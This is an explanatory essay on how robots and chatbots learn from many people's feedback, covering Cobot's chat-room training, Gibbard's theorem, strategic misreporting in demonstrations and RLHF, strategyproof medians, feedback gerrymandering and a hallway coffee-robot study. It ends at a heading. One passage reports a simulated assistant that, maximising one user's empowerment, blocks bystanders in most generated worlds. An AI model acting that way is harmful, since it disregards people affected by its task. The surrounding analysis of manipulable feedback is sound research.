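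A simplified version of the mixing shows how much say this gave User M. Suppose M is in the Living Room with four people whose policies pick all nine actions equally often. Two of the nine are roll calls, so each of these four policies picks one with probability 2/9, or about 0.22. If Cobot gives the five policies equal weight, the probability of a roll call is

(0.99 + 4 × 2/9) / 5 ≈ 0.38

Now suppose that Cobot had pooled everyone's feedback into one policy. M supplied about 19 percent of the events. If the pooled policy followed M's wishes to that extent and was otherwise indifferent, the probability would be

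0.19 × 0.99 + 0.81 × 2/9 ≈ 0.37

The two results are almost the same only because five people happen to be in the room. The pooled policy would stay at 0.37 whoever was there.

| Who is in the room | Separate policies, mixed equally | One pooled policy |
|---|---|---|
| M alone | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| M and four indifferent people | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| M and nineteen indifferent people | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Four indifferent people without M | 0.22 | 0.37 |

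With pooling, people who had never met M would have had to sit through M's roll calls. The effect could have been worse than the table suggests, because a learner that maximises the pooled reward will settle on one action even if its lead over the others is small. If the other users' feedback roughly cancelled out, M's enthusiasm might have provided that lead.

Shelton's full method could give M less than 0.38. The learned policy for M was so far from random that it must have chosen one of the two kinds of roll call almost every time. The algorithm would treat the other four policies as preferences for an even mix, like Bob's, and vote against M's favourite on their behalf. If there were only one situation to vote on, the favourite would get 0.2 and the other eight actions 0.1 each, so the two kinds of roll call would total 0.30. That is fair if the four people enjoy variety. If they don't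 care what Cobot does, it deprives M of some roll calls without benefiting anyone, and a flat policy doesn't show which is true.

In the real experiment, M's rewards and the learned policy ranked the nine actions in almost the same order, and Cobot's behaviour moved strongly towards M's preferences whenever M was present. Isbell and colleagues found similar results for User S. Some policies also depended on circumstances. User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its usually empty home room and trained it there, apparently with different preferences from the ones P had in company.

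These results are good evidence that Cobot could learn what a dedicated teacher wanted and act on it when that teacher was around. They provide little evidence about whether other people in the room enjoyed the outcome. The researchers did not run a pooled version for comparison, and they considered it virtually impossible to replicate an experiment in a live community.

### Why the rewards fell

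Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, whereas average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning is working. Users gave less feedback per action overall, counting both rewards and punishments, so the drop was not due to more punishment.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so a feature that delighted them when it was new could later irritate them. The second is that once Cobot was doing what users wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. The researchers' best evidence for the second explanation is that Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned to do what they liked.

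But M and S may have grown tired of teaching. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) discusses both possibilities and reports an experiment whose results fatigue cannot easily explain. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, the dog did this badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the passable route, which was safe but roundabout. People judged the first step of that route by what they had come to expect. On a scale from −50 to 50, those whose dog had been bad gave it an average of +9.8, those whose dog had been passable gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

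MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the agent would otherwise do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the state, Q is the value of taking action a in that state, and V is the value of following the current policy. Suppose User M is alone with Cobot and values a roll call at 1 and everything else at 0, ignoring later effects. While Cobot chooses at random, V is 2/9 and a roll call has an advantage of 0.78. Once Cobot picks roll calls with probability 0.99, the advantage falls to 0.01, so M has almost nothing left to teach Cobot, even though M likes roll calls as much as before.

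An algorithm that treats each reward as a direct measure of how much people like a behaviour can mistake this for a loss of interest. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this error with an older algorithm, TAMER. They used many rapid rewards to teach a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove off, because TAMER used the smaller reward to lower its estimate of the behaviour's value. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the robot's current behaviour, so any reward strengthens the behaviour and silence leaves it unchanged. With COACH, the robot learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes, though its trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to teach it. The researchers suggest testing COACH on the chat-room problem.

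Silence can mean other things too. Isbell and colleagues speculate that User B ignored Cobot when he was with many friends. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study the same ambiguity in chatbots, where a user who likes an answer may or may not copy it. They write the observed signal as

Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer and T is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on it. An uncopied answer could be a bad one, or a good one that the user saw no reason to copy. Suppose users like 80 percent of answers and copy one in ten of those they like. An uncopied answer then still has a 78 percent chance of having pleased. If they copy nine in ten, the chance drops to 29 percent.

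Wang and colleagues' learning system estimates both liking and disposition for each answer. They tested it on datasets of explicit ratings, hiding some ratings according to rules they had chosen. It is less certain how well the system would work when real people say nothing for their own reasons, which on a street include never having noticed the robot.

### What Cobot had that a street robot lacks

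Cobot could collect feedback from User M 594 times because the user kept returning under a name it recognised. A guest with a name like Blue_Guest was probably harder to follow. A pedestrian who passes a robot only once would leave it with a nearly uniform policy, like those Cobot learned for most of its users. Cobot could recognise a character by name without learning who the user was offline, whereas a robot would need something like a face to recognise a person. Cobot's users also addressed their reward and punish commands to it, while a frown on the street may not be about the robot.

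Only people in the room had a vote, which was reasonable for a chat room because they were the ones who had to put up with Cobot's remarks. On the pavement, the same rule would give a vote to the woman against the shop window and the man in the road, but not to the customer waiting indoors.

Besides voting, LambdaMOO users had other controls over Cobot. Any user could issue a command that stopped it from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, even if others were enjoying it. Certain regulars could order it to ignore a particular player, and users could opt out of its statistics. Some people still complained that Cobot made the Living Room noisier and changed how people behaved there. They could "gag" Cobot, which hid all its text from them, but a pedestrian has no equivalent way to hide a delivery robot on the pavement.

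## What theory says about serving people who want different things

Cobot gave everyone in the room an equal vote, and nobody could get a better result by lying about their rewards as long as the other votes stayed fixed. In practice other people respond, so a designer would like honesty to be each person's best choice whatever the others do. An *aggregation rule* is a method for turning many people's signals into one decision. It is *manipulable* if someone can gain by misrepresenting what they want, and *strategyproof* otherwise. A theorem from the 1970s shows that very few rules are strategyproof when there are more than two options, and it applies to robots that learn from several people.

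### One robot with several principals

An *assistance game* models one robot and one human. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward without knowing at first what it is. The two share a goal, so the human has every reason to teach the robot honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to N humans who may want very different things.

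Each human i has a private reward function Rᵢ. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, each person first gives the robot a demonstration, for example by steering it through the task. The robot then looks for the course of action τ that maximises

W(R₁(τ), R₂(τ), …, R_N(τ))

where W is a goal that the designer chooses. It could be the sum of everyone's payoffs, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N, or the payoff of whoever does worst, min(R₁, R₂, …, R_N). Fickinger and colleagues mostly use the sum.

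The robot tries to maximize the total benefit to everyone, but each person wants the best result for themselves and will choose a demonstration to get it. This gives people a reason to mislead the robot, which the single human in an assistance game never has.

Honest demonstrations can also fall short, because they show only what each person likes best. Suppose one person values three routes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle route has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person will demonstrate it. An earlier paper under the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), examines a robot that watches for a while and then commits to one action. Such a robot eventually loses nothing if it watches one person who always demonstrates their favourite, but with several people its losses can keep growing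 for as long as it acts.

### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the central result in 1978. Suppose people may want anything at all, and you need a rule under which nobody has to guess what the others will do. The rule must then let one person decide, or choose between only two options, or use a lottery to pick among rules of these two kinds.

The exact version needs some definitions. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, considers a finite number of players, options and strategies. A *game form* assigns a lottery over the options to every combination of strategies that the players might choose. A strategy is *dominant* for a player if no other strategy would serve that player better, whatever the others do. A game form is

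- *straightforward* if every player is sure to have a dominant strategy, whatever their utilities;
- *unilateral* if only one player can influence the outcome;
- *duple* if the outcome always comes from one fixed pair of options.

The theorem, as Fickinger and colleagues use it, is that every straightforward game form is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple ones. A technical condition excludes strategies that are dominant only for knife-edge utilities. Gibbard had already proved a version for ranked ballots in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). The only straightforward schemes of this kind that never choose an option everyone ranks below some other option are lotteries over dictators.

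The permitted rules are safe because nobody gains by misrepresenting what they want. Suppose a robot can pass on the wall side, pass on the kerb side or wait. If it picks one person at random and does what that person demonstrated, your demonstration matters only when the robot picks you, so you do best by showing what you want. If it considers only two of the options and takes a majority vote, backing the one you like less can only help that option win. In an ordinary vote on all three options, someone whose favourite has no chance may do better by backing their second choice, and whether their favourite has a chance depends on how everyone else votes.

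The theorem applies to learning from demonstrations because a strategy can be any choice from a finite set, not just a ballot. If the robot's world has finitely many states and actions and the task has a time limit, there are finitely many possible demonstrations. Any algorithm that turns N of them into robot behaviour is then a game form, however complicated it is.

Economists often avoid the theorem by restricting what people can want or by charging them for their influence. Fickinger and colleagues use neither remedy for robots, because rewards for real tasks take many forms and their model has no payments. The theorem guarantees only that under any other rule, someone's best strategy will sometimes depend on what the others do. It does not establish how often someone would benefit from lying.

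### Ten seconds to get four

A common way to learn from demonstrations is *feature matching*. The algorithm describes each demonstration by numerical features φ, such as speed or distance from the kerb, and finds a reward function whose best behaviour has the same features on average:

expected φ of the robot = (φ(τ₁) + φ(τ₂) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N

Suppose four people take turns steering a delivery robot past a busy shop door, and the robot learns how many seconds to wait there. Three of them want it to wait 2 seconds and honestly show it 2. The fourth wants 4. If he shows 4, the robot will wait 2.5 seconds. To bring the average up to 4, he needs to show

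4 × 4 − (2 + 2 + 2) = 10

so he makes the robot wait 10 seconds and gets exactly what he wants.

The other three can exaggerate in return, but they cannot show a wait shorter than 0. If all three show 0, he can show 16 and the average is 4 again. The robot then waits 4 seconds even though three of the four people want 2, because there is more room to exaggerate upwards. A cap on the demonstrations would limit this effect. With a maximum of 10 seconds, for example, the average would end up at 2.5.

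Under some voting rules, few people could do the computation needed to find a useful lie. Feature matching is easier to manipulate, because Fickinger and colleagues show that finding the best misleading demonstration is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly even when the robot has many features. They see the same kind of exaggeration in the pranksters who fed racist messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

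People teaching a robot don't always gain by misleading it. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people teaching a robot on a grid of 30 squares with three features. The second person cared about the first two features, with weights of 0.9 and 1. This person did best by being honest when the other cared only about the first feature, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the other cared only about the third. Neither person could tell which situation they were in without knowing what the other wanted.

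### When a lie costs the liar something

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about the final outcome, which here is the robot's later behaviour. But a demonstration can have consequences of its own. If the robot is carrying the fourth man's own dinner while he demonstrates, a wait of 10 seconds makes that dinner later than he would like. Fickinger and colleagues write what each person tries to maximise as

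β × Rᵢ(demonstration) + expected Rᵢ(robot's later behaviour)

where β is how much the demonstration itself matters to the person compared with what the robot does afterwards.

Suppose the man loses 1 point for every second a wait differs from 4 seconds, both in his demonstration and afterwards. Each extra second he shows lengthens the robot's later wait by a quarter of a second. He gains 0.25 points from the later wait and loses β points in the demonstration, so lying benefits him only if β is below 0.25. With a hundred demonstrators the threshold would be 0.01, because each extra second he shows would raise the average by only a hundredth of a second.

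Fickinger and colleagues prove a bound that covers every rule, including ones much easier to sway than an average. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, then every rule is straightforward when

β > M

In a one-step task, demonstrating anything other than your favourite action lowers your reward by at least β, and changing what the robot does can raise it by at most M. The same argument works for longer tasks if M is the most a whole task can be worth. When rewards are not whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. If two actions are almost equally good, γ is tiny and the condition is very hard to meet.

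Even β > M is hard to satisfy. In a grid simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, the strategic person had an incentive to be honest only when β was above about 100. They note in an earlier paper that β rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot then acts. If a delivery robot learns from someone once and then makes thousands of trips, that person's β is very small.

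Smaller consequences can still reduce lying. Suppose three people vote on three options, the most popular option wins, and ties are broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Lying can help you only when one of the others votes for your second choice and the other votes for your third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to you on average, while a vote for your second choice makes it win. Lying therefore helps you if your second choice is worth more than 1/3 to you, which is true for exactly 1/3 of all possible utilities.

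Now suppose each voter also experiences the option they vote for, and this matters as much as the final result (β = 1). Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying and 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by being honest, so honesty is better. The share of manipulable cases falls from 1/3 to 1/9. In the remaining cases, the second choice is nearly as good as the first, so the liar gives up very little.

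Fickinger and colleagues don't discuss facial expressions or bystanders, but their argument suggests that a designer worried about deception has some reason to trust a bystander's detour into the road more than a frown. Anyone who wants to influence a robot can easily frown at it, whereas few people would step into traffic for that purpose.

This inference has limits. The effort makes it more likely that the man really wanted to get to the other side of the robot, but he may have been about to cross the road anyway. A person who cannot make a detour, such as a wheelchair user facing a high kerb, cannot signal a preference this way. Most passers-by don't know that a robot might be learning from them, so for now they have no reason to fake their reactions. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting and alignment methods, describes data labellers as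 strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

### Five rules on one pavement

Lying is only part of the difficulty. Suppose a robot carrying a dinner reaches a narrow stretch of pavement with ten people on it, and it can push through or wait. The payoffs below are invented, and they compare pushing through with waiting on the same scale for everyone.

Pushing through is worth +3 to the customer, who is indoors. It makes no difference to five of the pedestrians. Two others lose 1 each and frown. A wheelchair user loses 6 because the robot takes the only stretch wide enough for her chair, and she stops without speaking or changing her expression. Two children gain 1 each from watching, and each cheers five times. The robot scores every cheer as +1 and every frown as −1.

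| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of everyone's true payoffs | 3 + 0 − 2 − 6 + 2 = −3 | Wait |
| Sum of visible reactions | 10 − 2 = +8 | Push through |
| One vote per visible reactor | 2 for, 2 against | Tie |
| Customer only | +3 | Push through |
| Worst-off person | −6 if it pushes through, 0 if it waits | Wait |

The visible reactions in this scene are 11 points too favourable, even though nobody has lied. The children's repeated cheers overstate their gain by 8 points, and the wheelchair user's silence leaves out a loss of 6. The customer's absence leaves out a gain of 3, which partly offsets these errors.

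Giving each visible reactor one vote stops repeated cheers from counting more than once, but it still leaves out people who don't visibly react. A robot that recognised the wheelchair user's stop as an objection would find three votes to two for waiting, and would wait. If everyone could vote, including the customer, the vote would tie again, with three in favour, three against and five indifferent. A vote also ignores that one objector loses 6 while the others lose 1 each.

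The worst-off rule makes the right choice here, but it would be impractical as a general rule. If the wheelchair user weren't there, pushing through would have a total of +3, and nobody would lose more than 1 point. The robot would still wait, because pushing through would leave someone slightly worse off than waiting would. On a busy street, it might never deliver the dinner.

A less drastic method is to maximise the sum while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a fixed floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. Mathematically, the floor works like extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it. With a floor of −2, the robot would wait for the wheelchair user and push through when she was absent. When Wojtowicz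 and colleagues tried floors on people's preferences about chatbot answers, nobody ended up below the floor, but average welfare fell, and higher floors reduced it further. People might also overstate their losses to gain the floor's protection. On a pavement, it would be safer to base the floor on something the robot can measure, such as whether a wheelchair still has room to pass.

The customer-only rule needs no crowd-reading at all, which may make it attractive to a company. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated what such single-mindedness can do to a bystander. In their grid worlds, a user and a bystander each walk to goals that keep reappearing elsewhere, and an assistant moves boxes that can block their way. The assistant learns to maximise the user's *empowerment*,

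I(actions; later state)

which measures how much a person's choice of actions affects where things end up. The wheelchair user has almost none if she ends up stuck in the same spot whatever she tries.

Yang and colleagues then compared the bystander's empowerment under this assistant with that under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. Its objective did not include the bystander, so it had no hostile purpose. The range is too wide to estimate how often this would happen on real pavements, and the simulated bystanders never adapted to the assistant. But the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even in the same layout, so a narrow pavement is only part of the problem.

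### The price of making honesty safe

The same difficulties arise in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots that is also used in robotics. People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm estimates a reward function from their choices, and the system learns to score well on it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when each person answers strategically to influence the final policy.

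One of their examples fits the pavement if its two features are speed and room for pedestrians. Waiting for a gap scores (½, ½) and squeezing through scores (¾, 0). Person 1 cares only about speed, with weights (1, 0), and Person 2 only about room, with weights (0, 1). If both are honest, waiting has a total of ½ + ½ = 1 and squeezing through has ¾, so the robot waits. But suppose Person 1 pretends to dislike room as much as Person 2 likes it, and reports (1, −1). The robot now calculates a total of 0 + ½ = ½ for waiting and ¾ for squeezing through, so it squeezes through. Person 1's payoff rises from ½ to ¾, Person 2's falls from ½ to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

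Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, a single strategic person can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, that person steers the policy by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Making the method fully strategyproof also limits what it can guarantee. With k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, or a tenth for ten people. The proof builds on Gibbard's results. If one fixed person decides, that person may slightly prefer an option that is worthless to everyone else over one that everybody likes. If the method considers only a fixed pair of options, both may be nearly worthless.

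These are worst cases, and results can be better with people's actual preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices in four areas to measure how much of the highest attainable welfare is lost under a *random dictatorship*, which is strategyproof because it picks one person by lottery and does what that person wants. The loss was 15.7 percent for choices about who should receive a kidney, 26.0 percent for chatbot answers, 31.0 percent for the distribution of donated food, and 41.8 percent for dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare. The loss was smaller where people agreed more.

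In theory, the loss from a random dictatorship has no upper limit. It is worst when one person or a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this pattern did not generally occur in their data, but a wheelchair user among hurried pedestrians comes close to it, so their percentages may be too optimistic for a pavement. In the invented scene, if an indifferent dictator flips a coin, a robot using a random dictatorship would push through half the time and score 1.5 points less on average than if it waited.

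Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that when an RLHF algorithm pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, the trained model has the same effect on welfare as answering each question the way a randomly chosen labeller would. This is strategyproof if the labellers answer without random error and the training questions match those the model later faces. A labeller can only pick a side and so cannot exaggerate, but strong feelings count for no more than weak ones. This result is compatible with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, because the RLHF methods they showed to be manipulable reward exaggeration by estimating how strongly each person or group feels and then maximising a total or a minimum.

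### Medians and more teachers

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. In the shop-door example, the median of 2, 2, 2 and 4 is 2 seconds, and it is still 2 if the fourth man shows 10, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. But his honest wish doesn't affect the result either. If each person's error is the squared difference between the robot's wait and the one they want, the total error is 3 for the average of the honest answers (2.5 seconds) and 4 for the median. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) studies this "price of strategyproofness" for fitting lines to data that people report. When people also judge their own results by squared error, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a total error below d + 1 times the minimum, where d is the dimension of the data.

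For RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method estimates each person's reward weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it plans for the least favourable medians that fit the data. A person can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. As the numbers of people and comparisons both grow, the policy approaches the one with the highest total reward across people.

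The guarantee depends on assumptions that are likely to fail on a pavement. The robot must be able to adjust each feature independently, but on a narrow pavement more speed often means less room for pedestrians. Each person must make many comparisons, but a passer-by may give the robot only one frown. The median must also be close to the average. In the invented scene, the median payoff from pushing through is 0 because five of the eleven people don't care, so a robot that followed the median would ignore the wheelchair user's loss.

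More teachers are most useful when they agree on the goal and only make mistakes about it. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study this easier problem, in which there is one true objective and each source of feedback deviates from it by a limited amount. Over K rounds with m sources, their algorithm's total loss grows roughly as

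√(K/m) + ω

where ω limits each source's total deviation. Extra sources reduce the first term but not the second. An algorithm that pools everything as if it were unbiased can do far worse, with a loss of roughly ω√K. Over 10,000 rounds, that turns a deviation of 20 into a loss on the order of 2,000 instead of 20. The customer and the wheelchair user are in a harder position, because neither of them is mistaken about what they want.

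### Who is on the list

All of this mathematics assumes a given list of people. The definition of a multi-principal assistance game includes N humans, but the model does not determine whether a pedestrian is one of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise let the designer choose each person's weight. They call the question of who should make such choices a matter of governance and do not address it.

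The choice of whom to ask can matter as much as the formal list. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used recorded judgments from 104 people about whether chatbot conversations were unsafe. Each person's judgments counted for only three conversations, and each conversation had three judges. They used people's past judgments to predict who would object to what, then assigned judges to get as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. Every verdict was honest, and neither individual workloads nor the balance of men and women on each panel changed. A model trained on these verdicts flagged 72.37 percent of new conversations as unsafe, compared with 15.64 percent when the assignments ignored past judgments. With a different split of the same data, the rise was only from 0 to 5.02 percent, so the effect varies widely.

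A delivery company makes a similar choice when it decides where and when its robots learn. If the robots learn about narrow pavements only near offices at lunchtime, they may rarely meet a wheelchair user or a parent with a pushchair. In the invented scene, removing the wheelchair user from the list changes the sum from −3 to +3, and the robot pushes through. Removing the customer instead changes the sum to −6.

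## A coffee robot in a university hallway

Theories of aggregation start from a list of people and a clear signal from each. *Signal or 'Noise'*, by Stiber, Khan and colleagues, looks at the signals people give when a robot works in a public place with no researcher in sight. The team put a robot arm and a capsule coffee machine in a university hallway, where they served customers six hours a day for about three weeks. The robot recorded its customers but did not learn from anyone. The researchers studied the recordings to see whether a robot could learn from such reactions.

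Customers ordered coffee or hot chocolate on a touch screen and paid on the honour system. The researchers had programmed the arm to occasionally make one of four mistakes: leaving out the capsule, leaving out the cup, not pressing the button, or failing to pick up the finished drink. It then corrected the mistake, so people still got what they had paid for. It also made unplanned mistakes, such as dropping a capsule on the floor, which it did not correct.

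Forty-nine people took part in 39 complete interactions, which lasted about five and a half minutes on average. Thirteen interactions involved groups of two to seven people, and the other 26 involved one person each. The customers saw 43 errors across 25 of the interactions.

### A line of tape on the floor

The researchers marked out the recording area with tape. They put signs beside it and on the hallway doors saying that anyone who stepped over the line would be recorded. A depth camera detected when someone crossed the line, but the system did not store its video. The customer then had to consent on the touch screen before ordering, and the researchers kept a recording only if they had written consent.

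A robot that learns could use the tape as a simple way to decide whose reactions count. Everyone inside it has chosen to be there, and as customers they can fairly expect a say in how the robot makes coffee. But this rule leaves out bystanders almost entirely. Someone who frowned at the robot from across the hallway contributed nothing to the data. The researchers also left out at least eight visits in which people approached but never ordered, though people who give up on a robot may have opinions worth knowing.

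Tape does not stop sound, either, and customers talked to passers-by during 7 percent of the errors and, at other times, in 15 percent of the interactions. The researchers excluded the passers-by's speech from the data. A robot that learned on the spot would have to filter out that speech itself, and would then have only the customer's side of the conversation. If a passer-by made a joke and the customer laughed, the robot might attribute the laugh to its own behaviour.

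### Almost every error drew a reaction

People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. They smiled, talked, leaned in for a better look or reached over to help. This is much more encouraging than the laboratory conversations in which people noticed a robot's mistakes without showing it. People may have reacted more here because a missing coffee is harder to ignore than a rambling answer.

The people who analysed the videos could see when an error had happened and then look for a reaction, so the figure shows only that an error usually leads to a reaction. To detect errors from reactions, a robot would need an estimate of how often a reaction means that there has been an error.

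The robot could learn more from speech than that something was wrong. The researchers graded each sentence about an error from 1, for an instinctive "Oh, no no no", to 3, for a guess at the cause. They counted a sentence as volunteered information if it at least described the symptom. One customer said "hmm hot water" when they got their drink. Another suspected that the arm had not pressed hard enough to puncture the capsule, which is close to a repair instruction.

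People volunteered such information for 96 percent of the errors they saw in groups (22 of 23), but only 15 percent of those they saw alone (3 of 20). This is probably because people in groups were explaining things to each other. People talked to their companions during 51 percent of all errors and to the robot during 14 percent. Most of this speech was therefore implicit feedback, even when it was detailed, because the speakers were not trying to instruct the robot.

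Groups also talked more about other things. They produced 4.18 sentences a minute unrelated to the robot or the coffee, about 40 times the 0.10 for people alone. They volunteered information about the robot or the task 14 times as often, at 2.81 sentences a minute against 0.20. A robot listening to a group would therefore hear about two informative sentences for every three irrelevant ones. With one customer, it would hear two informative sentences for every irrelevant one, but only one informative sentence every five minutes.

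The robot would also need to understand what people say. Nine of the 39 interactions included speech in a language other than English, and in one case the researchers had to discard the audio because they could not transcribe it.

### How much a smile should change the robot's mind

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has just made an error, and then it sees a customer smile. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

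odds after = odds before × P(smile | error) / P(smile | no error)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the smile carries no information. A first attempt at the calculation could take the two probabilities straight from the published percentages, with these results:

| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors | Likelihood ratio | New belief, starting from 20% |
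|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away | 23% | 56% | 0.4 | 9% |
| Smiling | 60% | 62% | 0.97 | 19% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% | 1.1 | 21% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% | 7.7 | 66% |

By these figures, a smile is useless as evidence, but a shocked face is quite useful. People in the hallway smiled when things went wrong, as frustrated participants did in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*. They also smiled because the robot was a novelty, and somebody filmed it in 44 percent of the interactions.

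However, the two columns of percentages measure different things. The first is a share of errors, and an error with its reaction may take less than a minute. The second is a share of whole interactions, and one smile at any point outside an error is enough to count, so people had far more time to smile.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Reactions began 19 seconds after an error on average, and the first reaction lasted a little over 9 seconds, so allow half a minute per error. If smiles outside errors came at random and at a steady rate, and 62 percent of interactions lasting 326 seconds contained at least one, the share of half-minutes containing a smile would be

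1 − (1 − 0.62)^(30/326) ≈ 0.085

The likelihood ratio for a smile would then be 0.60/0.085, or about 7, and the robot's belief would rise from 20 percent to 64 percent. With the same correction, a shocked expression would raise it to 95 percent. These numbers are no more reliable than those in the table, because smiles don't come at a steady rate and some errors held people's attention for much longer than half a minute. A smile could be anything from useless to strong evidence of an error. To find out, researchers would have to compare stretches of video of equal length, with and without errors.

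Shock has a much higher ratio than smiling either way, but the evidence is thin. The 3 percent is one interaction out of 39, and one more shocked customer would have halved the ratio. Grimacing accompanied 21 percent of errors and never occurred outside them, so a robot using these rates as they stand would be certain of an error after one grimace. But with only 39 interactions, a true rate as high as 7 percent could have produced no cases, and the ratio would then be about 3.

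Physical help may be the most telling reaction, and detecting it doesn't require reading faces. People physically helped the robot during 44 percent of errors and never at other times. The system already had a camera that looked for hands in the arm's working space, but it used this only for safety, not to recognize errors. When it detected a hand, the arm paused and a speaker told the person to move their hand.

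People judged all the expressions in the hallway videos, and software would probably do worse. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which one task was to tell from a webcam video whether someone was watching a failure. The organisers' model had a balanced accuracy of 0.504 on nine people whose faces were not in the training data, where guessing scores 0.5. Three teams entered, and each beat the organisers' models in at least one task. The volunteers in those videos sat in front of a screen, without the phones that can hide people's faces when they film a robot.

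### Nineteen seconds late

The average delay before a reaction was 18.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. With a spread that wide, a few very long delays probably raised the average, so many reactions must have been much quicker. A robot still could not rely on any fixed delay, because customers were free to look at their phones, chat or wander off, and some noticed an error only when it affected them.

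The laboratory robot that Stiber, Taylor and Huang built ignored any reaction that came more than three seconds after its arm stopped moving. The hallway delay is instead measured from when a customer could first have recognised the error. A coffee robot's arm may still be moving 19 seconds after that. If a customer reacted then, the robot would count the reaction under the three-second rule, but could easily attribute it to the wrong movement.

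In one interaction, the arm dropped a capsule, made the loading motions without it, closed the machine and brewed a cup of hot water. A customer who reacts only to the water is reacting to a mistake made several steps earlier. If the robot assigned feedback to its latest action, as Cobot did, it would learn that it should not have delivered the drink.

These chains of consequences also give the robot more chances to learn what went wrong. Of 22 errors that the robot did not immediately correct, 14 drew further reactions as the consequences followed, and in nine of those cases the later reactions were more explicit. When the robot dropped the capsule, the first reaction was "Oh no", and a later one was a remark that the machine would not brew without a capsule. A robot that kept a log of its movements could match that remark to the capsule step, however late it came. For a learning system,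 waiting for the explanation may be better than acting on the first facial reaction, if it is acceptable to serve some hot water instead of coffee in the meantime.

Repeated errors changed the reactions again. Thirteen interactions had more than one error. In nine of them somebody stepped in to help, and in six somebody disengaged, for example by looking at a phone or walking away. A robot that interpreted silence as satisfaction could therefore be wrong just when it was performing worst. Three of the seven people who came back also reacted when the robot got something right that it had got wrong before, with remarks like "oh it worked this time". As with the virtual dog trained by online participants, their reactions depended on what they had come to expect as well as on what the robot did.

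### Faults that were not faults, and help that did not help

Some customers mistook three intended behaviours for errors. The arm gripped cups tightly so that it wouldn't drop them, pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, and took two cups at a time so that a full one wouldn't be too hot to hold. Suppose a customer winces at the grip. The robot could correctly work out who winced, at what, and that the wince meant disapproval, and her reaction should count because the coffee is hers. But if the robot loosened its grip in response, it might drop her next cup.

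She and the designers both want the coffee to arrive in the cup, but she is mistaken about the means because she doesn't know what the grip is for. A learning system that treats every negative reaction as evidence about the reward function will confuse what people want with what they believe about how the machine works. The two cups are a less clear case. A customer who thinks the second one is a mistake would probably accept it once she knew the reason, but a customer who dislikes the waste has a real objection, which explaining the designers' intentions would not resolve.

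Some of the 43 errors happened because a customer tried to help and did the wrong thing. The robot could not recognise the help and the customers did not realise their mistake, so the researchers attributed these errors to the robot. That is reasonable in a study of how people react to apparent robot failures, but it would be misleading in training data. If a customer puts a cup under the spout and the arm then arrives with another, everyone may grimace at the arm, and the robot would learn to avoid a movement that was correct until the customer intervened.

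### When everyone laughs

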